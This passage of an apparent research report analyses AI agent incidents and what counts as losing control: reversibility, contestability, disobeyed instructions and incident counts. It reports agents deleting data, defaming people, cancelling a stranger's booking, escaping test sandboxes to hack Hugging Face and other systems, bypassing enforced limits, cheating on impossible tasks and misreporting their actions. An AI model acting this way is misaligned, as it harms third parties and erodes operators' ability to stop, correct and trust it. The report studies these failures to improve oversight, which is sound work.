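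Undoing the result can also be technically possible but take so much work that hardly anyone could do it. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a forum user reports that Antigravity wiped their main drive and that a recovery program returned about 500,000 files without their names. At half a minute per file, sorting them would take over 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The user gave up. Nobody has verified the report, but software that recovers files from damaged disks is known to have this problem.

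The same user reports losing the seed phrases for some cryptocurrency. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores access to a digital wallet. If no other copy exists, the coins remain on the public ledger, but their owner can't move them and no company can restore access.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) treats extreme cost much like impossibility, describing a loss of control in which regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". Applied carelessly to everyday incidents, that idea would again confuse losing control with incurring an expense. Almost every mistake costs something to fix, and an operator who complains about a £50 repair bill has not lost control.

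A narrower rule avoids most of this problem. Cost and delay reduce control if they would stop the person affected from restoring what was lost while it still mattered to them. Suppose a specialist would charge £3,000 and take two weeks to recover a museum's deleted photographs. A national museum can pay, so it can still reverse the deletion, however annoyed its director is. A village museum with £500 in the bank can't, unless someone lends it the money. If the photographs were for an exhibition that opens on Friday, neither museum can recover them in time for the opening.

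Under this rule, someone who could afford the £3,000 but decides that the photographs aren't worth it has made a choice, like the traveller who kept the more expensive train ticket. The case of the 500,000 unnamed files is harder, because the user may have chosen to stop or may have had no realistic alternative. A reviewer can at least report the facts behind the judgement, for example "recoverable by a specialist for about £3,000 within two weeks", instead of marking the result "reversible".

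### How often agents do things that nobody can undo

Incident collections can't supply this rate, because they leave out the far larger number of actions that caused no trouble.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined individual tool calls (commands that agents send to other software) made through its public API. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged this from the content of the calls, and nobody checked its judgement by trying to reverse the actions.

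Even if few actions are irreversible, a long task can easily include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time, since 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.55. The real share of such tasks could be much lower than 55%, because real actions aren't independent. An agent that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible every few minutes, while one that edits files in a test folder may never do so.

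The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it is to tell from a command alone whether someone can undo it. On 24 April, Railway carried out the deletion request immediately, with no undo. Within days, Railway had changed its API so that the same request could be reversed for 48 hours. A model given only the command would have had no way to determine which rule applied, or that Railway had copies at another site.

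The opposite error is also possible. The Replit agent admitted to running `npm run db:push`, a routine-looking command that updates a database's structure. A reader couldn't tell from the command that live records were at risk, or that a rollback would restore them. The command that cut the small firm's backups to one day would look just as harmless.

The 0.8% also isn't a rate of lost control, since operators presumably asked for many of those actions. Researchers could get closer to that rate by sampling the actions nobody asked for, having the operator try to restore the earlier state in a copy of the system, and recording who managed it, how long it took and what it cost. This would be slower than having a model read a million commands, but it would test whether people could undo what the agent did.

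## Could the people affected contest what the agent did?

Affected people usually can't stop an agent or undo its work themselves, so they depend on being able to contest what it did. In the incidents with highly autonomous agents that Wang and colleagues studied, the people harmed often had no way to interact with the agent.

Suppose a library's agent cancels a reader's membership because it has confused her with someone who owes fines. She can't stop the agent or edit the library's records, but she can get her membership back if four conditions hold:

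- **Notice:** she learns that the library has cancelled her membership.
- **A reason or record:** she can find out why, or show that she returned her books.
- **Someone with authority:** a librarian will listen and can restore the membership.
- **A lasting remedy:** the agent doesn't cancel it again that night using the same mistaken data.

A reader who never learns of the cancellation can't contest it, even if the librarian is sympathetic. A full explanation doesn't help either if nobody can act on it.

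### Reasons, procedures and design

Researchers have described contestability in terms of reasons, procedures and system design. Huang and Grote focus on reasons, and their test is whether a person knows enough to demand that a decision be revoked. The reader would know enough if the library told her it had matched her to a debtor by surname.

Legal scholars pay more attention to the procedure. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that authorities must follow fair procedures before taking something away from a person. They compare ways of contesting along two axes, one from precise rules ("within ten days") to flexible standards ("promptly"), and the other from procedural rights to substantive ones. A purely procedural right might guarantee the reader a hearing without settling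 when the library has to give her membership back.

Alfrink and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, call a system contestable if it responds to human intervention throughout its life, from development to use. This is a helpful aim for designers but too broad for reviewing an incident, because the agent could meet it if the library's staff could correct it at any time, even if readers had no way to reach it.

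These accounts mostly assume that an organisation makes a decision about someone and can reconsider it. But an agent working for a private individual can also affect a stranger, who may then have no organisation to approach.

### The legal rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known right to contest. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. If the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

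The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights fairly broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, partly so that they can contest it.

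Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't itself entitle anyone to a different outcome. The Act originally set August 2026 as the article's starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. A reviewer must therefore check which provisions applied on the day of the incident.

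Many agent incidents fall outside both rights. Losing a place in a gym class is unlikely to count as a significant effect, and a false statement about someone isn't obviously a decision. The GDPR also excludes purely personal or household activity, and the AI Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use. If someone's personal agent removes a stranger from a queue, the stranger probably can't use either law to demand an explanation from the agent's owner.

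### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the submission. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. The post accused him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

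The maintainers kept full control over their code. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had written up this task to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

Shambaugh had much less power over the post. He could read all of it, but he had nobody to complain to because the agent's owner was anonymous. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He published his own account, but that didn't remove the accusations. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post up.

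A second false publication that week shows that people can contest a falsehood more easily when its publisher is identifiable. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. After he publicly asked for a correction, the site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The agent's owner came forward after six days, still anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the owner describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported someone's comment, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the complaints that followed only by telling the agent to "act more professional".

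Nobody has been able to check this against the agent's full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. In either of the first two cases, the owner kept control of the agent. The owner could send it messages and edit the blog, and had chosen not to be consulted.

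After the owner appeared, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. One difficulty with remedies for published attacks is that removing the attack can also remove the evidence of what happened.

The agent's post harmed Shambaugh's reputation, and he could do little to contest it, mainly because the owner had set up an agent that nobody could trace. The incident scored high in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' count of scheming-related behaviour, but that score doesn't measure what Shambaugh could do about the post.

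### The stranger on the waitlist

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, used an OpenClaw agent to book popular gym classes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April 2026. Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested the booking system by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, so Bird was now third.

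Bird told the agent to put the stranger back on the waitlist, but it couldn't. It told him that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the system checked permissions when someone tried to book or join a waitlist for another member, but not when someone cancelled for them.

Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), says the agent was unable to reverse the removal. But the gym's staff could presumably have restored the stranger's place by hand if someone had told them before the class. The agent had given Bird the person's user ID.

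Bird had the agent email the software provider about the flaw. He writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the email explained the vulnerability and suggested fixes, but he doesn't mention the displaced member. The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have contacted that person. A member who finds their name missing might assume they had cancelled by mistake, and would have little reason to suspect somebody else's agent.

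The stranger therefore lost a place in the queue and, because nobody notified them, had no realistic chance of getting it back in time. Bird could still direct and stop his agent, but he couldn't use it to repair what it had done. "It's not the end of the world," he told Australia's ABC. That is fair for a missed gym class, but Bird was the one who had moved up the list. If the queue had been for a hospital appointment, the same lack of notice could have done the stranger far more harm.

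Accounts differ on how far Bird prompted the removal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as the agent's response to his request to move up. The Next Web cites the ABC's account that the first cancellation came before he had asked for anything. It also quotes a security researcher who argues that Bird invited the trouble by requesting something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. How far Bird prompted the removal affects whether the agent overreached and how much blame he deserves, but it doesn't change the stranger's situation.

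The evidence that the agent removed anyone from the waitlist is weaker than the coverage suggests. Bird wrote in a post that the agent was able to bump other members off, but not that it did. The published evidence that it did comes mainly from the agent's messages, and agents have been wrong about their own actions before. Replit's agent, for example, falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of a database. The gym's booking records could show whether the agent removed anyone.

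If the stranger did find out and wanted compensation, it isn't clear whom they could pursue. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to the ABC, listed the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the flawed booking system. The gym would still be the obvious one to ask for the lost place back, since it runs the queue.

### A correction that lasted three days

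The next case shows how a remedy can fail after a company has accepted a complaint, although Microsoft Copilot was answering a question rather than acting through tools. In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman. It had attributed to him the crimes of people whose trials he had covered. It also gave out his address and phone number.

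Bernklau found out only because he had looked himself up. Microsoft tried to remove the false claims, but Wang and colleagues report that they came back after three days. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* also says they returned "after a few days".

When a newspaper corrects an online article, later readers see the corrected version. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so suppressing one answer may not remove whatever produced it. Before recording a chatbot's claim as corrected, a reviewer should repeat the question over several weeks and in different words.

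Bernklau also turned to the authorities. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Bavaria's data protection officer contacted Microsoft. The GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected fits his complaint better than Article 22 does, but it's hard to enforce if the system keeps regenerating the error. Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026) reports that Bernklau's legal action initially failed.

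Publicity had some effect. When The Decoder's writer asked Copilot about Bernklau, it drew on a German broadcaster's report and said an AI system had falsely accused him. That is much better than calling him a criminal, but it still links his name to the accusations, and few people in his position can count on a broadcaster to cover their case.

An Air Canada customer did better that same year, after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ruled that a chatbot is part of the company's website, as the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) recounts. A single payment from a known company could settle his claim, whereas Bernklau needed every future answer to be right. The German prosecutors were also applying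 criminal law, so they had to look for a person who had committed the offence, while the tribunal only had to decide who should pay.

Bernklau knew what Copilot had done, had a record of it, and got Microsoft to listen, but he got no lasting remedy. Microsoft could still change or withdraw Copilot, though it struggled to keep one correction in place.

### Can an agent take away the power to contest?

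A sceptic could reply that institutions determine whether people can contest an agent's action, so the lack of a way to contest it shouldn't count against the action. A gym decides whether to employ someone to handle complaints, and courts decide which claims to hear. These arrangements exist, or don't, before the agent acts. The prosecutors in Tübingen would have given Bernklau the same answer whatever crimes Copilot had invented.

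This is largely right about Bernklau and Shambaugh. If people had no way to complain before an incident, the agent didn't take one away. A reviewer should record the gap as a fault in the law or in how the operator set up the agent. The gap still makes the incident more serious, because a false accusation does more damage to someone who can't get it removed.

But a challenge also depends on notice and records, and an agent can remove both. Suppose the library's agent, while tidying up, deletes the unsent letter telling the reader that her membership has been cancelled, along with the loan history showing that she returned her books. The reader doesn't know she has anything to contest, and if she does go to the librarian, neither of them can establish what happened. With the letter and the history, she could have cleared up the mistake in minutes. The deletions reduced her control even though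 the librarian's authority and the library's complaints procedure hadn't changed.

A reviewer can separate the two kinds of problem by comparing the four conditions after the agent's action with how they would have stood without it. The waitlist case has elements of both. The agent told Bird what it had done and to whom, so it didn't hide the removal, and he or the software provider could have passed that on. But the booking system may have recorded the removal as an ordinary cancellation by the member. If it did, the agent also left the stranger with a misleading record, and a gym employee who looked it up would probably have concluded that the stranger had changed their mind.

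## Is ignoring an instruction already a loss of control?

In several of the incidents so far, someone had told the agent not to do what it did. Jason Lemkin's agent, for example, deleted his database during a code freeze. Such a case is better described as overreach than as a loss of control, unless the operator's other means of control fail too. The alternative is to count every such case as a loss of control, because operators control agents by giving them instructions. That reasoning fits operators who have little except instructions to rely on, so they need an exception.

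### The case for treating instructions as controls

Most people direct an agent by writing to it. A museum curator who can't program may have no other way to tell an agent which photographs to leave alone. If the agent can disregard her instructions, she doesn't have reliable control over it, even if it follows them most of the time.

Instructions can have a large effect on what a model does. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real third-party systems during hacking exercises. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic reran the model from parts of that transcript, it kept engaging with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67%, but adding a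 note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

Bouke describes a similar result from *The Missing Boundary*, a study by Ying and colleagues. Agents caused forbidden effects in 62% of runs after their restrictions had degraded. When the researchers restored the original restriction, the rate fell to zero, although the agents still had the tools to break it. In runs where the restriction dropped out of a summary of the conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction apparently did, the rate was 87%. An instruction that makes this much difference is a working means of control, so an operator whose agent no longer follows it has lost some control.

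Developers can't always get agents to stay within their instructions. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, sometimes even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AI companies have huge financial incentives to prevent this "and they still can't do it".

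### The case for counting every means that still works

An agent can disobey without changing what anyone is able to do. The agent that used American spelling on the museum's labels ignored the curator, but she could still correct the labels and stop the agent.

Even a serious attempt to disobey may fail. In one study that Bouke cites, agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, they attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The agent was just as disobedient in the 20 runs where the attempt failed.

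An operator can also lose control of an agent that follows its instructions. The small firm's agent stayed within its instructions when it cut backup retention to one day, but the firm still lost its older copies.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the same Scientific American article that describing an AI as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. Treating every broken instruction as a loss of control can also hide those decisions, because the instruction may have been ambiguous, or someone may have relied on a written request as if the software enforced it.

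The two sides partly disagree about what a single failure means. Suppose the museum's agent follows 49 out of every 50 instructions. When it ignores one, one of the curator's means of control has failed once, but she still has as much control as she had the day before, because her instructions were never fully reliable.

An operator would lose control if a change made the agent stop following her instructions, for example if the software dropped them from its summary. The result of a single lapse can also reduce her control, as when the agent deletes a backup she told it to keep. If the agent ignores an instruction to stop, she has lost the power to intervene unless another way of stopping it works in time.

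### Attempts, barriers and safe stopping

Bouke's model, published in October 2026, makes the dispute more precise by separating what an agent tries to do from what its surroundings allow. The agent makes a series of attempts at a task. On each one, the chance $e$ that it causes an effect outside its permitted scope is

$$e=a\times b$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and $b$ is the chance that such an attempt succeeds.

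Suppose a curator forbids her agent to publish draft pages, but each time it attempts a task there is a 20% chance that it tries to publish one anyway. If the website's permissions let 5% of those tries through, the chance $e$ that a draft goes online is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If they let half through, $e$ is 10%. The agent is equally disobedient in both cases, but a draft is ten times as likely to go online in the second.

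Instructions and training mainly reduce $a$, while permissions and isolation mainly reduce $b$. Halving either $a$ or $b$ halves $e$. If $b$ is zero, disobedience has no outside effect. If $b$ is 1, every forbidden attempt succeeds and $e$ equals $a$, so only the agent's willingness to follow instructions protects the operator. The first view is then largely right, because weakening an instruction weakens the operator's control.

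An agent can also finish the task properly, with chance $s$ on each attempt, or stop safely, with chance $g$. Stopping safely means that it reports that the task can't be done, or refers it to a person, and then does nothing more. Bouke calls these competing outcomes because whichever happens first ends the run, and an agent that has stopped can't go on to break its limits. If the chances stay the same throughout and nobody else stops the run, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within $K$ attempts is

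$$F_E(K)=\frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right],\qquad h=s+g+e$$

In Bouke's example, the agent has ten attempts and never stops safely. If $e$ and $s$ are both 0.01, the chance that the run ends within ten attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.183. Half of those endings are out-of-scope effects, so the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.0915 (Bouke prints 0.092). If $e$ and $s$ are both 0.10, that chance is 0.446. In both cases the agent is as likely to finish properly as to break its limits, and with unlimited attempts both chances would approach 0.5. The second agent's figure is higher only because its runs tend to end in fewer attempts, so a reported failure rate means little unless the number of attempts is known.

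Safe stopping matters most when the task is impossible. If $s$ is zero, $e$ is 0.10 and the agent never gives up, it has a 65% chance of breaking its limits within ten attempts and is certain to do so eventually. If it also has a 10% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, the chance of breaking its limits within ten attempts falls to 45%, and it never exceeds 50% however many attempts are allowed.

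ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks that agents can complete only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. Bouke points out that this doesn't prove the model simply stopped more often, since the option to flag might also have made it less inclined to cheat.

The two factors also affect each other. An agent that is blocked may give up or look for a way round the barrier. Anthropic found both reactions in limited tests of a system that blocks dangerous actions. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again.

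More importantly for a reviewer, neither $a$ nor $b$ shows whether anyone can undo the effect. The curator can take down a draft page in a minute, but she can't retrieve a donor's address from people who have already read it. Bouke describes out-of-scope effects as realised loss of control, but in this report's terms they are successful overreach, and some don't reduce anyone's control.

### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

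Bouke examined 22 incidents that developers, evaluators or public bodies documented between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were experiments whose design kept any effect inside the test environment.

In 13 incidents, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In the remaining four, one agent stopped when it recognised its targets were real, one stopped after it had already broken in, one tried to stop and couldn't, and one contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke counts that last agent as having gone out of scope, because the operator hadn't approved the contact.

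These reports don't give the number of blocked attempts, so 20 out of 22 doesn't measure the chance that a disobedient agent succeeds. Only one of the 22 incidents occurred in ordinary use, so the sample is also a poor guide to how agents behave in offices and homes.

The audit supports paying attention to barriers. In 19 of the 20 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the internet. But Bouke didn't ask whether anyone could reverse the effects, so the audit can't show how many of the incidents reduced somebody's control.

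The count of agents that continued also depends on judgement. When a second coder independently reread the reports, the two coders agreed on stopping behaviour in 77% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Bouke then tightened the rule to count a case only if the report states that the agent carried on.

### The agent that tried to give up

The agent that couldn't stop was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was testing in January 2026. It was supposed to retrieve hidden text from a target machine, but it accidentally made the machine unreachable. The agent recognised that it could no longer do the task and used a command to abort, which failed because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. It tried to give up seven more times.

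The agent then looked for other ways to reach the target, found an open route to the internet and broke into an outside party's computer. There it collected passwords, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the agent used up its text allowance.

A reviewer who looked only for ignored instructions might find none. The prompt falsely stated that the agent had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it could attack. The first failure of control was in the test software, which didn't act on a request to stop. In Bouke's model, this agent had a real tendency to stop but no chance of stopping safely. A record of only the final outcome wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that never tried to stop.

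The broken command doesn't excuse everything that followed. The agent could have done nothing until its allowance ran out, and it never questioned whether it was authorised to enter the other computers. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, largely because of the attempts to abort. That is a reasonable view of the agent's behaviour, but the outside party's computer was still easier to break into afterwards.

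Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August because its first search of old transcripts missed it. For seven months, the outside party could hardly have complained to the right company unless it had traced the intrusion itself.

### Disobedience as an early warning

On a middle view, disobedience is a warning even if it hasn't yet reduced anyone's control. An agent that tries a forbidden action when a barrier blocks it may well try again where there is no barrier. According to Bouke, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI took this view of the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Security and Technology reasoned similarly when it placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 of its warning scale.

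The institute gives a smaller example from OpenAI. Staff had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its test environment so it could submit them publicly on GitHub. The submission may have done little damage, but the model had got past an enforced limit as well as a written one, so its operator had good reason to check what else that limit was failing to block.

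The Hugging Face breach began with warnings of this kind. OpenAI was running a difficult security test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

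OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert on 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the board |
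| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Agents had caused an internal service to fail | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 19 July | A new alert flagged suspicious activity | Staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day |

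OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in June, and it began stopping runs on 19 July. Its main weakness was that the people who could stop the evaluation didn't understand what they were seeing. But its control had also weakened. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, so the repairs had failed within days, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

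Hugging Face had less power over the agents. It detected the intrusion and contained it on its own systems, but it couldn't switch off agents that another company was running. It first announced the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and the two companies didn't attribute the attack to OpenAI's models until 21 July.

The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can replace the credentials but can't undo the exposure of the data. The agents also reached an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform was not compromised and that the customer had left an entry point open.

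The impossible tasks help explain why the agents kept going. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that ExploitGym's creators suspected some of its tasks had no solution, and that OpenAI's models reached the same conclusion. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, so in Bouke's terms both $s$ and $g$ were close to zero.

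Bouke quotes the investigators' conclusion that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Some agents refused to take part for that reason. OpenAI set the period that the outside investigation covered. According to METR (2026), that period ended on 13 July, so it leaves out the last six days before the runs began to stop.

Most disobedience is trivial, so the middle view needs a way to pick out the warnings that matter. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That makes sense for a test, which can usually resume later with little harm. A hospital would need a different rule for an agent managing patients' medication.

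### Refusing openly and resisting a stop

An agent can also disobey by refusing a request. If the museum asks its agent to write a misleading appeal for donations and the agent says it won't, the director may be furious but can still write the appeal, use another tool or switch the agent off.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes refusal from resistance to being stopped. It lets Claude behave "like a conscientious objector", which means Claude can disagree and decline to take part in projects it finds abhorrent. But if someone with the proper authority tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent this.

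The constitution gives the first view some support, because its list of safe behaviours includes staying within sanctioned limits. But not undermining human oversight is a separate item on the list, so a model could fail at one without failing at the other.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*,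 2026). A model that follows the draft will therefore sometimes disappoint its operator by failing a task so that the operator stays in control.

A refusal has this benefit only if it is open. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the constitution as saying that Claude needn't give its reasons for declining but should be transparent that it isn't helping. If the museum's agent secretly did a poor job of checking the backups, the curator would have no reason to ask anyone else to check them.

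Developers who try to reduce users' annoyance can make agents less likely to stop. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure, but staff found the other much more usable, and Anthropic released the more usable version. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the released model's unusually poor behaviour. The versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions, so staff may have preferred the released version for reasons unrelated to the impossible tasks.

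### When a refusal leaves nobody else to act

A polite refusal can still reduce control if the operator can't intervene or repair something without the agent. Suppose a scheduled job will erase a museum's catalogue and its backup at midnight. At 11:50 the curator asks the agent to cancel it, but the agent suspects that someone is impersonating her, says so and declines. She can still save the catalogue by phoning her IT contractor if he can cancel the job in five minutes, but she will lose it if only the agent has access to the schedule and the contractor is asleep.

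The agent's refusal reduced her control, because the museum had made the agent her only means of changing the schedule, and she could have saved the catalogue if it had not refused. This is true even if the agent had good grounds for suspicion and the museum was mainly at fault for giving her no other means. A defender of the agent could reply that it took nothing away, since the job would have erased the catalogue even if the agent had never existed. That is true compared with a museum without an agent, but this museum had made her depend on one.

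The timing of a refusal matters for the same reason. The constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. If an agent erases the museum's old catalogue and then refuses to finish copying the new one, the curator is worse off than if it had refused at the start. Anthropic accepts that overcautious refusals have serious downsides, although it holds that refusing never violates the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

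Microsoft's preference for failing a task over working around the rules has the same limitation. It protects only an operator who can take over when the agent fails. The curator could have done so at 11:50 if the museum had given her her own login.

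## What do incident counts built on complaints measure?

Incident counts built on complaints mainly measure how often people notice something they dislike and write about it. They can show that a kind of failure happens, but they are poor evidence of how often operators lose control, because they include many cases in which the operator kept control and leave out losses that nobody noticed.

Three studies from 2026 illustrate both problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues looked for pushback in coding session logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, searched X for posts about AI systems behaving alarmingly. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas collected fault reports from GitHub.

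| Study | How a case enters | Cases | What the main score grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A developer corrects the agent or objects in the log | 16,118 | Damage, and how easily someone could reverse it |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Someone posts a screenshot or chat link on X | 698 | Strength of the evidence for scheming |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Someone reports a fault on GitHub | 547 | Damage and repair effort combined |

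### Pushback in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. They gathered 20,574 sessions, publicly shared by developers, from 1,639 code repositories. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to read each session and identify possible episodes, which produced 29,896. In a second pass, they used the model to remove those that the quoted evidence didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged about 93% to be genuine.

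A trivial episode counts the same as a serious one. In one episode, a developer asked whether a web page could be split into numbered pages, and the agent instead made it load more items as the reader scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. In another, an agent changed a login system's settings in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data.

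The developer with the login system swore at the agent at length. Tang and colleagues print the swearing because they argue that the intensity of pushback "is itself a signal of misalignment severity". The anger matched the damage here, but a tired developer may swear just as much at a misplaced button. Shaffer Shane and colleagues handle this better by telling their model to "Score the behaviour, not the reaction".

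GPT-5.4 also graded what each episode had cost:

| Outcome | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage to the system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to the system, hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Outcome not visible | 0.91% |

Of the three studies' scales, this one comes closest to recording control, because it separates damage that a quick revert would fix from damage that takes substantial rebuilding. It doesn't record who could revert the damage, or whether the developer could have stopped the agent. In most of the 11 worst episodes, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its actions. One agent, for example, rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. In five of the 11, the damage reached systems outside the project.

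The entry rule also excludes cases where the agent did something the developer hadn't asked for but didn't visibly object to. These made up about 15% of the candidates that the second pass rejected, or roughly 2,060. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of friction, since the developer may have been happy with the result. But the same rule would exclude the case of the small firm whose agent cut its backups to one day, because nobody there complained.

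### How far to trust the figure of 11

Two researchers independently graded the severity of 100 episodes and gave the same grade to 71. GPT-5.4 matched their final grade in 64. Tang and colleagues report raw agreement because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if coders nearly always agree. They are right about kappa, but the raw agreement on severity is also low.

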